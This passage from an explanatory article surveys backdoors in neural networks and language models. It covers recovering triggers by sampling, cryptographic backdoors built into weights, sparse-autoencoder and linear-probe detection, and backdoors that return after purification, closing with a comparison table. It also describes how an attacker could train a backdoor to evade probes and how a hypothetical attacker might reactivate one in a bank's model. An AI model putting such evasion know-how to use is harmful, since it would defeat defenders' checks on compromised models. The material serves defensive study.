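A less fixed trigger can be much harder to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated it. This tests the idea of sampling from the model's memory, not the whole scanner.

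The method is even less suited to cryptographic backdoors. Snoogle writes the verifier or the secret direction directly into the weights, so the model is never trained on triggering examples that it could memorise.

Learned backdoors also leave traces inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters in which fixed triggers switch the language from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it. The researchers knew the triggers, so the study shows that the mechanism can be found, but not that a defender without that knowledge would find it.

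The *Compositional Threat Analysis* paper describes related work in which researchers trained models to turn harmful on a hidden cue. Simple linear tests on the models' internal activity could detect when a model was about to do so, even without examples of the cue. An attacker who knew the test could train the backdoor to avoid it. The theorem for Sparse Backdoor would rule out efficient tests of the weights even if the bank knew how Snoogle had built the attack, but only if the parameters were in the required range.

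### When a purified model relearns

All these experiments measure purification by how often the known trigger still works, but a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the backdoor mechanism. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned apparently purified image classifiers on a very small number of poisoned examples, and the backdoors quickly came back. They could also reactivate a backdoor by changing only the inputs. They attribute this to the purifiers not moving the models far enough from the backdoored ones.

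This is a practical risk for a bank that keeps updating its model with customer records, because Snoogle's customers could supply a few poisoned ones. It also makes the low success rates after fine-tuning less reassuring. On house numbers, fine-tuning reduced Sparse Backdoor's success rate with ResNet-18 to 3.1%, but only for the old activation. If part of the spike remained, Snoogle might be able to compute a new activation for the repaired network. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* doesn't test this, and the two 2026 papers don't try to make a purified network relearn its backdoor. Training new final layers would protect the bank better, because none of the original spike would be left to restore.

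The table compares the implementations. The success rates in the last column are those after purification.

| Construction | Guarantee | Network type | Purification tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature verifier, Ngo and colleagues | Theorem against auditors who only query the model | ResNet-18 with a separate verifier | None | Unknown |
| Planted collisions, Bogdanov and colleagues | Statistical theorem for networks with a frozen random first layer | Small embedding network | None | Unknown |
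| Sparse Backdoor, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Conditional theorem against a noisy reference, with experiments outside its range | Small convolutional network, ResNet-18, vision transformer | Fine-tuning the final layers | 3.1% to over 99% success |
| Amplified class direction, Eggen and colleagues | Conjecture, plus detectors that failed | ResNet-18, vision transformer | Pruning, clipping, weight noise, fine-tuning | 35% to 100% success after pruning, clipping or noise |
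| Poisoned training data, Souly and colleagues | None | Language models | Further training on clean text | Slow decline, at a rate that depends on the poisoning |
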